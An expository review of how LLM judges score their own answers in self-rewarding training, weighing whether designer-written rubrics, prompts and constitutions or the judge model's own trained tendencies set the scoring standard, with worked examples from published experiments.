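# How much designer-written prompts and rubrics determine the scores a model gives its own answers

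## How a language model scores its own answers

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. After its first training, on large amounts of text, it makes a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers correct this in a later stage called post-training, much of which relies on comparison. A rater decides which of several answers is better, and training shifts the model towards answers of that kind. The first raters were people, which gave the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human ratings are expensive, so developers have handed a growing share of the rating to models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more and that of one from a capable language model at under a cent.

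A language model prompted to score or compare answers is usually called a judge. It reads the request, the answer and a judging text, which the developers wrote for it to apply and which may be a scale, a list of criteria or a principle. In self-scoring, the judge is the same model that wrote the answers. No person or stronger model provides the scores, so the judging text looks like the main outside source of a standard. How much of the standard it supplies matters to anyone who hopes to steer a model by writing down what it should value. Anthropic, for example, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, a long document on how they should behave. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

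### One request through the loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a simple version of the loop. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and a smaller set of examples of judging. A separate, fixed model writes new requests. One might be to explain why the sky is blue.

The model writes four answers to a request, which differ because it samples each word from a range of likely ones. The same model then gets a new prompt containing the request, one of the answers, a scoring scheme from 0 to 5, and an instruction to justify the score briefly and end with the number. It scores each answer three times, because its score for the same answer can vary, and the software takes the average. If the averages are 3.0, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3, the request forms a preference pair with the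 4.3 answer as the winner and the 3.0 answer as the loser. The other two answers are not used. If all four answers tie, the request produces no pair.

Yuan and colleagues collected 3,964 such pairs and trained the next version of the model on them. That version then wrote and scored its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training the version after it. The scoring prompt stayed the same throughout.

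### From scores to a changed model

The training step in that loop is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model with a frozen copy from before the step, and for each pair it measures how far the model's probability of writing the winner has moved relative to the copy, and likewise for the loser. Then it adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network) to widen the difference. With y⁺ for the winner, y⁻ for the loser, π for the model's probabilities and π₀ for the frozen copy's, the quantity to minimise is

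−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. Pairs that the model still has the wrong way round pull hardest. "Making the better answer likelier" is slightly loose as a description, because only the gap counts: as Lambert points out, the probabilities of both answers can fall, with the loser's falling further.

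In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers instead of a pair, each gets a score, and the update makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant that subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.

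Both methods therefore use scores only to compare answers to the same request, so adding half a point to every answer's score would not change the trained model. Ye and colleagues had three models grade the answers that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave to a set of hard medical questions. Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288 on average, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave it 0.250, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147. Ye and colleagues attributed the difference to mistakes by the weaker graders. Those mistakes would harm training only if they favoured some answers over others, which can't be determined from the averages.

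### Three kinds of judging text

With the prompt that Yuan and colleagues wrote, the model scores an answer by adding up points. The answer earns one point for being relevant and giving some information, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and so on, up to a fifth for being expert and free of padding.

A constitution is a set of written principles that a model consults when it criticises or compares answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses sixteen short principles about harmlessness. One begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continues with an instruction to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. It includes no definition of harm and no scale, so the model has to rely heavily on its own judgement.

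With a weighted rubric, developers instead write specific criteria for each request. Lambert reproduces instructions for writing such rubrics for science questions. Following their style, an essential criterion for a question about energy in a closed system might be that the answer states that total mechanical energy is the same before and after the event. An important criterion might be that it calculates the figures for each stage, and a pitfall might be failing to mention that friction is negligible. The judge answers yes or no for each. Ye and colleagues turn these verdicts into a score by adding up the points for every criterion met, dividing by the total positive points available, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. If the three criteria carry 5, 3 and −1 points, an answer that meets the essential one, skips the figures and falls into the pitfall scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

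*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions given to a judge by how finely they divide the evaluation. Holistic instructions require one overall verdict, analytic ones a score on each of several dimensions, and atomic ones a yes or no on each small proposition. The constitutional principle is holistic and the weighted rubric is atomic. The additive prompt is harder to classify because it lists separate criteria but the judge returns only a total. Finer criteria should leave the judge less room to apply its own idea of quality, but they still leave some, because a criterion like "explains clearly" needs nearly as much interpretation as a whole principle.

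### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Yuan and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, score pointwise, which means the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two answers and picks one. Bai and colleagues label the answers A and B, stop the prompt just before the letter, and read the probability the judge gives to each. If the judge gives A 80 percent, the training example records 80 percent rather than simply recording A as the winner. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict these probabilities and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

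Pointwise and pairwise scoring have different drawbacks. Pointwise scores cluster. When Yuan and colleagues prepared their examples of judging, so many answers had a score of 4 that they discarded some examples to balance the scores. Pairwise scoring is better at separating answers of similar quality, but the order in which the two answers appear can affect the result. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, avoids this problem by putting each response in its own prompt. Comparing every pair of answers also requires more judgments. Four answers need four pointwise scores but six comparisons, and ten answers need ten scores but forty-five comparisons.

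Researchers can check either format against people with the same measure, pairwise accuracy: how often the judge orders two answers as human raters did.

### What a score depends on

Before judges read texts, developers mostly trained reward models, networks that take a request and an answer and return a number. Whatever criteria such a network applies lie in its weights, where nobody can read them. *EvoLM* (2026) contrasts this with a judge whose score is a function of the question, a written rubric and the answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the judge's own parameters into the definition as well. Together they give

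s = J(q, a, t; θ)

with q for the request, a for the answer, t for the judging text and θ for the judge's weights. In self-scoring θ does double duty, because the weights that score the answer also wrote it. It also changes after every round of training while t stands still.

The content and presentation of the judging text can vary separately. The content is what the text requires of an answer, such as relevance or a correct dose. The presentation is the wording, order, numbering and layout of those requirements. If scores change when someone swaps the order of two criteria or replaces numerals with letters, the text has affected the scores, though hardly in a way its writers intended.

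The rule that combines verdicts on single criteria into one score is easy to overlook, but it can change which answer wins even when every verdict stays the same. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) have a model check its answers against a task-specific rubric and against the eight sections of a general document on how it should behave. They take the share of yes verdicts on each list and multiply the two shares. Under this rule, an answer that meets all four criteria of its rubric but complies with only two of the eight sections scores 0.25, and it loses to an answer that meets two criteria and complies with five sections, which scores 0.31. A plain average would give them 0.63 and 0.56, so the first answer would win. Both would fail under a rule that requires every check to pass. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule than multiplication at another stage of the project,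 where they fine-tune the model on its best answers and drop any answer that falls short on even one section.

It also matters whether software or the judge does the arithmetic. SIGMA uses software, which applies the developers' rule exactly as written. An additive prompt asks the judge to add up the points itself, and nothing forces the total to match the criteria.

The rest of the standard must come from outside t, and most of it is in θ. A judge has tendencies from its training, whatever the judging text says, and these make up its own standard. Training on human-labelled examples of judging can add to this standard directly. Yuan and colleagues had the model use the five-point prompt to score answers that people had already ranked, and kept 1,630 judgements that agreed with the human order. Training on these raised pairwise accuracy from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The prompt was the same before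 and after, so the designers' words cannot explain the gain. The model may have learned the raters' taste, or only how to use the scale properly, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two.

Chance also affects the score, because the judge samples its words just as a model writing an answer does. Yuan and colleagues therefore average three judgments. Ye and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-32B's agreement with physicians stayed between 0.668 and 0.671 (on a scale where 1 is perfect). This suggests that the randomness has little effect on the judge's overall quality, but it is weaker evidence about any single score, since random errors largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts.

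### Two claims about where the standard comes from

The claim under test is that the scoring standard comes mostly from the designer's text. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics as specifications for measurement, takes a strong version of this view, treating one judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. If so, developers who want different scores should rewrite the text, and competent judges that read the same text should largely agree.

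The rival claim is that the text mostly activates a standard the model already has. On this view, training on human preferences has given the model fairly settled tendencies about what counts as a good answer, and words like "helpful" or "well-organized" in a prompt activate them. Many other prompts would have had the same effect, and the model would only partly follow a prompt that required something unusual.

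Changing t makes J a different function of the answer, so the statement in PReMISE is hard to deny if taken literally. But the two functions can still put nearly every pair of answers in the same order, and training depends mostly on that order. The dispute is about how much changes, and for which texts.

There is already some reason to take the rival claim seriously. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which models often relied on their own interpretations of common criteria instead of following the prompt. Models also confuse criteria with one another, so a fluent answer may score higher on relevance too. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes with criteria that either matched or opposed the crowd's preference. Stating the criterion could lead the models to favour either answer,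 so the text did affect their judgements, but their accuracy was markedly lower when the criterion opposed the crowd's preference. The paper attributes this gap to preferences the models absorbed from the crowd in training. That explanation fits the results, although the experiment did not trace the gap to any particular training data.

Some developers deliberately combine written rubrics with the model's own judgment. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's model, describes a stage in which the model compares its own answers in pairs against several sets of written rubrics. The developers can make some rubrics mandatory, but the model may still "weigh them against its internal priors". They had earlier trained the model on preference datasets to give it an initial ability to judge. The report does not specify how much the rubrics and the model's own judgment each contribute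 to a score.

### Separate judges and self-scoring

Many of the relevant experiments use a judge that did not write the answers, which lets researchers hold the answers fixed and change only the text or only the judge. Even Constitutional AI, often the first example people give of a model supervising itself, takes its comparison labels from a separate feedback model, usually one with only its initial training. In SIGMA, by contrast, one model invents the tasks, writes the rubrics, answers, judges and learns. The developers write only the general document and the prompts, so their text shapes most of the judge's criteria only indirectly.

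Findings about how a judge model responds to its judging prompt should mostly apply to self-scoring, because a model that scores its own work still reads a prompt. If reordering the criteria changes its verdicts on other models' answers, it probably changes its verdicts on its own answers too. Effects of the order in which two answers appear also apply, but only when self-scoring is pairwise.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reviews earlier research which found that judges recognise and favour text they wrote themselves, and later work that tied this to how familiar the text is to the judge. Such favouritism plainly distorts comparisons between models. In self-scoring, all the candidates come from the same model, so a flat bonus for its own writing would not change their ranking. But a bonus for familiarity would tend to favour the answers most typical of the model. This is an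 inference from work on separate judges and would need its own test.

Studies that use a fixed outside judge also can't show whether a judge's standard drifts. In self-scoring, the judge changes with the model, so its standard could shift even if the prompt and rubric stay the same. Early results are fairly encouraging. Yuan and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy rose from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 percent over successive versions, and Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's ability to grade did not decline while it trained on its own scores. But the first study covers only three versions of one model, and both measure agreement with human raters, which could hold steady while the judge's preferences shifted on matters where the raters had no clear view.

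## What would show that the standard comes from the designer's text

If the designer's text supplies the standard, scores should follow what the text requires. If the text mostly activates a standard the model already has, scores should stay roughly where that standard puts them, even when the text requires something else. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by watching one judge use one prompt, because a judge will often give the same scores whether it applies a sensible rubric or ignores it. They therefore keep the answers fixed and change one thing at a time. They can change the text's content or only its presentation, reverse one criterion, or give the same text to another judge.

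### Changing the content

Suppose a developer adds the criterion that an answer about travel must state the cost of each option. If the judge applies this criterion, answers that omit the cost should lose points, answers that state it should keep theirs, and some pairs of answers should change order. This pattern would be good evidence that the standard comes from the designer's text. A drop in every score would be much weaker evidence, because the longer rubric may have made the judge stricter in general. A uniform drop also would not change what the model learns.

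If the scores don't change, either the judge ignored the new criterion or it was already taking cost into account. Running the judge without a rubric helps to tell these apart. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, did this with reports on security flaws in simulated cloud systems. When asked only for an overall verdict, their three judges, all Claude models, passed every correct report. If they also pass those reports with a rubric, that doesn't show that the rubric had any influence. The reports that missed a flaw are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all of them without a rubric and none of them with six hand-written checks, so the checks must have made the difference.

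The aggregation rule also complicates content experiments. If an answer must pass every check, adding checks lowers the pass rate even when each check is nearly accurate. Asgari and colleagues give the example of ten checks that each wrongly fail 5 percent of correct answers. If the errors are independent, only about 60 percent of correct answers pass all ten. A researcher who sees only the pass rate can't tell these errors from a demanding standard.

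### Changing only the presentation

A judge that applies a rubric's content should give the same scores as long as that content stays the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers on a scale, so that 1 instead of 5 meant excellent, and then converting the scores back. Judges don't always repeat their scores, even at temperature 0, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice to see how often each judge agreed with itself.

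This baseline separates two models that otherwise look about equally steady. On a set of 1,600 summaries, scores matched across the two numberings 80.8 percent of the time for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 81.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When the rubric stayed the same, Gemma matched its own scores 97.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2 percent. Reversing the numbers therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

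To measure how the phrasing of a scoring instruction affects scores, researchers have to paraphrase the instruction while keeping the checklist and the answers fixed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one prompt measure only the randomness of sampling, since every run uses the same phrasing. Even three paraphrases give only an imprecise estimate of the effect of phrasing.

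It's also hard to change only the presentation. Asgari and colleagues had a judge use ten checks to find claims in answers that their sources didn't support. Of the answers that people had judged faithful, the judge passed 41 percent when the checks were laid out as a checklist and 75 percent when they were written as a single paragraph. They attribute the difference to aggregation, because a judge reading the paragraph as a whole doesn't fail an answer over one borderline inference. If so, the new layout also changed the rule for combining verdicts.

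If rewording a prompt changes the scores, that is evidence against the view that the prompt only activates a settled standard. But it doesn't show that the designer sets the standard, because wording can affect scores in ways the designer didn't intend. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria alone could shift a judge's average score on one criterion by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, and designers don't normally choose the order with that effect in mind.

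Stable scores under rewording are ambiguous too, because a judge whose scores did not depend on the rubric at all would pass a rewording test perfectly. The same judge therefore also needs a test that changes the rubric's content. If its scores change with the content but hold steady under rewording, that would support the view that the standard comes from the designer's text. If they barely change with the content but shift sharply with the wording, that would suggest that incidental phrasing matters more than either the designer's standard or the judge's own.

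In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric alone, without the answers, and it did better than chance. They took this as a warning that the wording of rubrics biases verdicts, whereas Asgari and colleagues cite it as consistent with the standard coming from the rubric. The result doesn't establish either interpretation, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the rubric would partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, and they ran a further experiment with the criteria reversed.

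### Reversing a criterion

Reversing a criterion would help show whether the standard comes from the designer's text or from the judge itself. Suppose one criterion requires a medical answer to name a starting dose and the reversed criterion requires it not to. Every answer meets exactly one of them, so a judge that applies the text should reverse every verdict. If the judge instead applies its own standard, which favors naming a dose, its verdicts should stay the same. Verdicts that follow one version of the criterion more reliably than the other would suggest a mixture of the text and the judge's own standard. The Qwen3 models that were less accurate when criteria opposed the crowd's preference fit this pattern.

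Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge. Its verdict changed as expected in only 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. Taken alone, this result seems to strongly support the rival claim that the standard does not come from the designer's text.

However, the researchers also kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. A judge that misses a change in the answer this often may be bad at the task, so its failure to respond to reversed criteria doesn't show that it was applying a standard of its own. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. The researchers checked both, but any remaining mistakes would have lowered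 the rates further.

The wording of the reversed criterion also matters, because a faithful judge's verdict is guaranteed to change only if the new criterion exactly denies the original. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a dose fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose". A more convincing experiment would use exact denials and first confirm that the judge can tell whether an answer has the feature in question. If the judge's verdicts still didn't reverse, lack of ability would be a much less likely explanation.

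### Changing the judge

If several judges give the same scores when given the same text, the standard may come from that text. But judges with similar training might agree without any text, so we need to measure how much more they agree when given the rubric. If they disagree despite having the same text, the disagreement comes at least partly from the judges, who may apply their own standards, lack ability, or guess about points the text leaves open.

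In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, how much the choice of judge mattered depended on the rubric. With the hand-written checks, the three judges passed between 95.8 and 100 percent of correct reports. With a general 1-to-5 scale and a pass mark of 5, Claude Haiku passed 12.5 percent, Sonnet 56.2 percent and Opus 79.2 percent. The judges had little room to disagree on concrete checks, but their results on the general scale mostly reflected how readily each one gave top marks. All three models come from Anthropic, though, and judges from different companies might agree less even on concrete checks.

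*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used a more varied panel of five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. Disagreement would occur in about half the conversations even if each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13 percent of the time. For two rules, at least one model disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations, which would require each model to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time.

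He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told every model how to interpret them, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. Disagreement generally fell, although for one rule only a few of the twelve interpretive strategies helped. So part of the disagreement probably came from gaps in the text that more text could fill, rather than from standards the models would apply whatever the text said.

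### Why a share of variance can mislead

It's tempting to combine these experiments into one number. Researchers can have several judges score the same answers with several texts and calculate how much of the spread in scores goes with each factor. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, use the standard formula

η² = SS(factor) / SS(total)

where SS is a sum of squared distances from the overall average. An invented example shows how it works. Two judges score the same answers with two rubrics, and the table gives the percentage that pass.

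| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Rubric 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 51 | 37 | 44 |

The two rubric averages are each 36 points from the overall average of 44, so the rubric's sum of squares over the four cells is 4 × 36², or 5,184. The judge averages are each 7 points from 44, which gives 4 × 7², or 196. The squared distances of the four pass rates from 44 add up to 5,416, which leaves 36 for the interaction. There is an interaction because the judges differ by 20 points under rubric 1 but only 8 under rubric 2. The rubric accounts for about 96 percent of the variance, the judge about 4 percent, and the interaction less than 1 percent.

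If rubric 2 were instead a rewording of rubric 1, judge A might pass 88 percent under it and judge B 72 percent. Both rubrics would then average 80 percent, so the text's sum of squares would be zero. The judges' averages would be 89 and 71, each 9 points from 80, so the judge's sum of squares would be 4 × 9², or 324, out of a total of 328. The judge therefore accounts for about 99 percent of the variation.

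Only the second text differs between the two calculations; the judges and rubric 1 stay the same. A developer might rewrite the rubric after seeing the first result and replace the judge after seeing the second, but neither share is a fixed property of the judges or of rubric 1. The text's share was zero in the second calculation because both texts required the same thing. In a real study, Mehrabi and colleagues found that the judge accounted for about seven times as much variance as the prompting strategy, but all nine of their strategies used the same rubric and five-point scale. Their result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the rubric required something different.

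An average change of zero can also hide changes in individual judges. In the invented example, the rewording lowered judge A's pass rate by two percentage points and raised judge B's by two, so the average stayed the same. Mehrabi and colleagues found larger changes in opposite directions in real models. Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered that of Aya Expanse, a model from Cohere, by 0.32.

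Geneticists have argued about the same problem for decades. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, argued that such shares are local because they depend on which genes and environments are present in the population. A simple change in the environment might completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher had warned in 1918 against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" (quoted in Bourrat, 2022).

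Lewontin argues that if two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. A rubric and a judge are like the second pair, since neither produces a score alone. Lewontin allows an exception for effects that add up. If changing the rubric moved every judge's scores by the same amount, that effect wouldn't depend on which judges were in the study, but the shares assigned to rubric and judge would still depend on how different the rubrics were.

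Lewontin's argument has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a rough consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability says little about causes, but also lists philosophers who defend heritability analysis or a causal reading of it. Lewontin preferred a full table of how each genotype turns out in each environment, but nobody can produce one for complex human traits. Researchers who study judges can produce a similar table by having one judge score the same answers with as many rubrics as they like, and that table is more useful than the shares calculated from it.

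Treating the texts as a sample would justify the shares only if there were a population to sample from. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies in common use, which is reasonable for conclusions about those strategies. But there is no comparable population of rubrics a developer might write, so it's unclear what total the text's share would refer to.

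### Three meanings of "determines"

The claim that a text determines the scores can be about what makes scores differ, what would change them, or who wrote the standard.

The share of variance a rubric explains in a particular set of scores can differ greatly from the effect of rewriting it. If a company uses one rubric for everything, the rubric explains none of the differences among its scores, because every answer is graded against the same text. Yet rewriting the rubric might change nearly all of the scores. Developers who want to steer a model mostly need to know the effect of a new text, which they can learn only by changing the text and comparing the scores.

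A text can control the scores without expressing the designer's standard. Asgari and colleagues also had a Claude model write checks for the security reports. The checks failed nearly all the correct reports, mostly because they required things the task hadn't called for, such as advice on fixing the flaws. The checks determined the results, but the model had supplied those requirements. Conversely, if a designer wrote down exactly the standard the judge already applies, the text would express the designer's standard, but removing it would not change the scores.

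### Whether a text can fix its own application

One objection is that no text can determine scores alone, because a reader has to apply it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a related feature of rules their open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. A criterion like "explains clearly" leaves many such cases for the reader to decide.

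A rubric can also have clear criteria but leave open how to weigh them against each other. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most twelve words. The rubric lists all four features as criteria but gives no weights, so a judge that picks a winner has to supply the trade-off itself. If the first two criteria count for 0.35 each and the others for 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, but if the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

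Pan and colleagues tested how often judges do this. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 such conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption it needed. Even when told to leave conflicts undecided and not to count criteria, six other models picked winners in 9 to 81 percent of cases. Every one of these choices that stayed the same after the two answers swapped places favoured the answer that met more criteria. With reasoning switched on, three models broke those instructions only twice in 9,720 judgments. Better reasoning can therefore help a judge follow a rule, but it can't reveal a trade-off that the designers never specified.

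Designers could add instructions for interpreting the rubric, but the judge would have to interpret those too. This regress is part of a problem that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's example. Someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant an operation that matches addition for smaller numbers but otherwise gives 5. Every past sum fits both meanings. Pointing to a general rule for addition doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

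The argument proves too much, because it applies equally to human graders and to arithmetic. It therefore gives no reason to think a model's reading of a rubric is less settled than a person's. It also applies to vague and precise criteria alike, although the difference between them is obvious in practice. He and colleagues reduced disagreement by adding instructions, even though a sceptic could have misread those too. How far competent readers agree when they apply a text is what matters for training, and researchers can measure it.

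Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, however. According to dispositionalism, one reply to Kripke's sceptic, what people mean by a word depends on how they are disposed to use it. If the same were true of a judge, the rubric would mean whatever the judge's weights led it to do, and the judge could never misapply it. Kripke objected that meaning concerns how people should use a word, not how they will use it. To check whether a judge has applied their standard, developers therefore need something to compare its verdicts with, such as their own verdicts on a sample of answers.

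The source of the verdicts also matters. Pan and colleagues analysed comparisons in which four people each rated two answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and chose an overall winner. They applied a fixed rule that the winner had to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons when they applied it to that rater's own verdicts on the three criteria, and in 28.8 percent when they applied it to the average of the other three raters' verdicts.

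## The five-point prompt used in self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues gave their model a short scoring prompt, which other researchers have since copied nearly word for word. Yuan and colleagues also tried a second prompt on the same model and ran the training loop both with and without human-ranked examples of judging. Their paper therefore shows unusually directly what the prompt's wording contributed and what came from elsewhere.

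### Scoring an answer by the five criteria

The table paraphrases the five criteria, each worth one point, and applies them to an invented answer. Someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model replies: "Lower the egg into boiling water, cook it for six minutes and cool it under the tap. People have eaten eggs for thousands of years."

| Point | What earns it | The egg answer |
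|---|---|---|
| First | Relevance and some useful information, even if parts are missing or off the subject | Yes |
| Second | Dealing with a large part of the question, but leaving it partly unresolved or without a direct answer | Depends on the reading |
| Third | Answering the basics usefully, whether the text sounds like an AI assistant or like a blog | Yes |
| Fourth | A clear AI assistant's perspective, with a direct, comprehensive, organised and helpful answer that may still be a little wordy or unfocused | Arguable |
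| Fifth | A perfect fit to the question, with expert knowledge, engaging writing and nothing extraneous | No, because of the last sentence |

Most people would probably give this answer a 4. It loses the fifth point for the remark about history, and the fourth criterion allows for a little padding. But the second criterion, read literally, gives a point only to answers that don't fully resolve the question, and this one does resolve it, so the total drops to 3. A judge might also withhold the fourth point because a comprehensive answer would mention the size of the egg, which would leave 2. It is also unclear whether an answer that misses one point can still earn the next. Phrases like "another point" and "a third point" suggest that each point depends on earning the one before, in which case an answer that missed the second point would stop at 1. Judges who agree on the facts about eggs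 could therefore give this answer anything from 1 to 4.

Read literally, the prompt allows no answer to score 5, because an answer comprehensive enough to earn the fourth point would already have lost the second. Yet in a side experiment, Yuan and colleagues collected 11,254 answers that the model had scored 5, so it evidently didn't apply the second criterion literally. It may have read the clause charitably, as most people would, or picked a total without counting points, but in either case the score depended partly on something the prompt didn't state.

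The awkward clause is probably left over from an earlier prompt that Yuan and colleagues adapted. Li and colleagues had used that prompt to select training data, some of it built from web documents. It is multiple-choice, with the judge picking from descriptions of five levels of quality, numbered 1 to 5. The description of level 2 has to exclude better answers, so it makes sense there to mention that the answer isn't direct. The additive version turned most of the old shortcomings into concessions, introduced by phrases like "even if", though the second criterion kept the "but".

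Other parts of the prompt also fit the earlier task better. The criterion about sounding like an AI assistant helps weed out blog posts, but in self-rewarding training the same assistant writes all four candidate answers, so the criterion will rarely distinguish between them. The prompt also includes an instruction to use web search knowledge as necessary, although Yuan and colleagues note that their model couldn't search the web. Even a prompt that works well can contain requirements that nobody chose for its current use, so a given line may not reflect what the designers value.

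### Two prompts on the same model

Yuan and colleagues tested the additive and multiple-choice prompts on Llama 2 70B after it had learned from human-written answers but before it had seen any examples of judging. The test covered about 190 requests, with an average of just under three answers each, which people had already ranked. Pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model put in the same order as people did, was 65.1 percent with the additive prompt and 26.6 percent with the multiple-choice prompt. The model reproduced the full human ranking for 10.1 percent of requests with the additive prompt and 1.1 percent with the multiple-choice prompt. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.25 with the additive prompt and −0.18 with the multiple-choice prompt.

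The two prompts describe much the same standard. Both put a helpful answer that reads like a blog post in the middle of the scale and reserve the top for a focused answer with expert knowledge. If a prompt only activated a standard that the model already had, two prompts this similar should have produced similar scores, but this model's scores were very different. The result also gives little support to the opposite claim, that the designers' standard determines the scores, because that standard barely changed. Yuan and colleagues think the model struggled to break the multiple-choice question into smaller questions about separate aspects of an answer, which the additive prompt had already done. If they are right, the wording mattered because it made the standard usable by a fairly weak judge.

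Ties could explain why the accuracy of 26.6 percent is lower than guessing would produce. An evaluation may count a pair as a miss when the judge gives both answers the same score but people preferred one. A judge that tied on half of all pairs and guessed on the rest would then get a quarter right. Missing scores could also lower accuracy if the software counted them as misses. Yuan and colleagues found that a model without judging examples didn't always produce a score in the required format.

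The negative correlation is harder to explain by frequent ties and random guesses, which should give a correlation of about zero. If the figure is an average over about 190 requests, chance alone would seldom move it more than about 0.11 from zero, although that margin would be wider if requests whose answers all got the same score were excluded.

Judging by the other published figures, the accuracy measure probably left out ties. Yuan and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. After training on examples of judging, the model's pairwise accuracy was 78.7 percent. If that were a share of all pairs, at most 21.3 percent could be in the wrong order, and τ would be at least 0.57. The reported value is 0.25. The two figures are much easier to reconcile if accuracy covers only pairs with different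 scores, while ties pull τ towards zero. In that case, when the model used the multiple-choice prompt and gave two answers different scores, it ranked nearly three out of four pairs in the wrong order. This reading is not certain, because differences in how the two measures average over requests might explain some of the mismatch.

Format failures could reverse the order only if they affected some answers more than others. For example, if the software recorded a missing score as 0 and the model more often failed to finish its verdict on long, detailed answers, good answers would get low scores. The model may also have sometimes taken option 1 to mean first place. Either explanation would make the reversal an accidental result of the scoring format. Reading a few dozen of the raw verdicts would probably show whether either is correct.

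The two prompts also differ in more than layout. The multiple-choice prompt lists extra faults, such as a numbered list that doesn't start at the beginning or an opening sentence that repeats the question. It has no score of 0, and it ends with an instruction to think step by step. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 38.5-point gap. Yuan and colleagues chose the additive prompt because it did best among several they tried, which inflates its result a little but can't explain a gap that large. The gap might well be much smaller for a current model, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and this copy had little training in following unusual instructions.

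### What the judging examples added

The model wrote the explanations and scores in the judging examples itself. Human preferences affected the examples only through selection, which kept verdicts that matched human rankings. Training on these examples raised pairwise accuracy from 65.1 to 78.7 percent.

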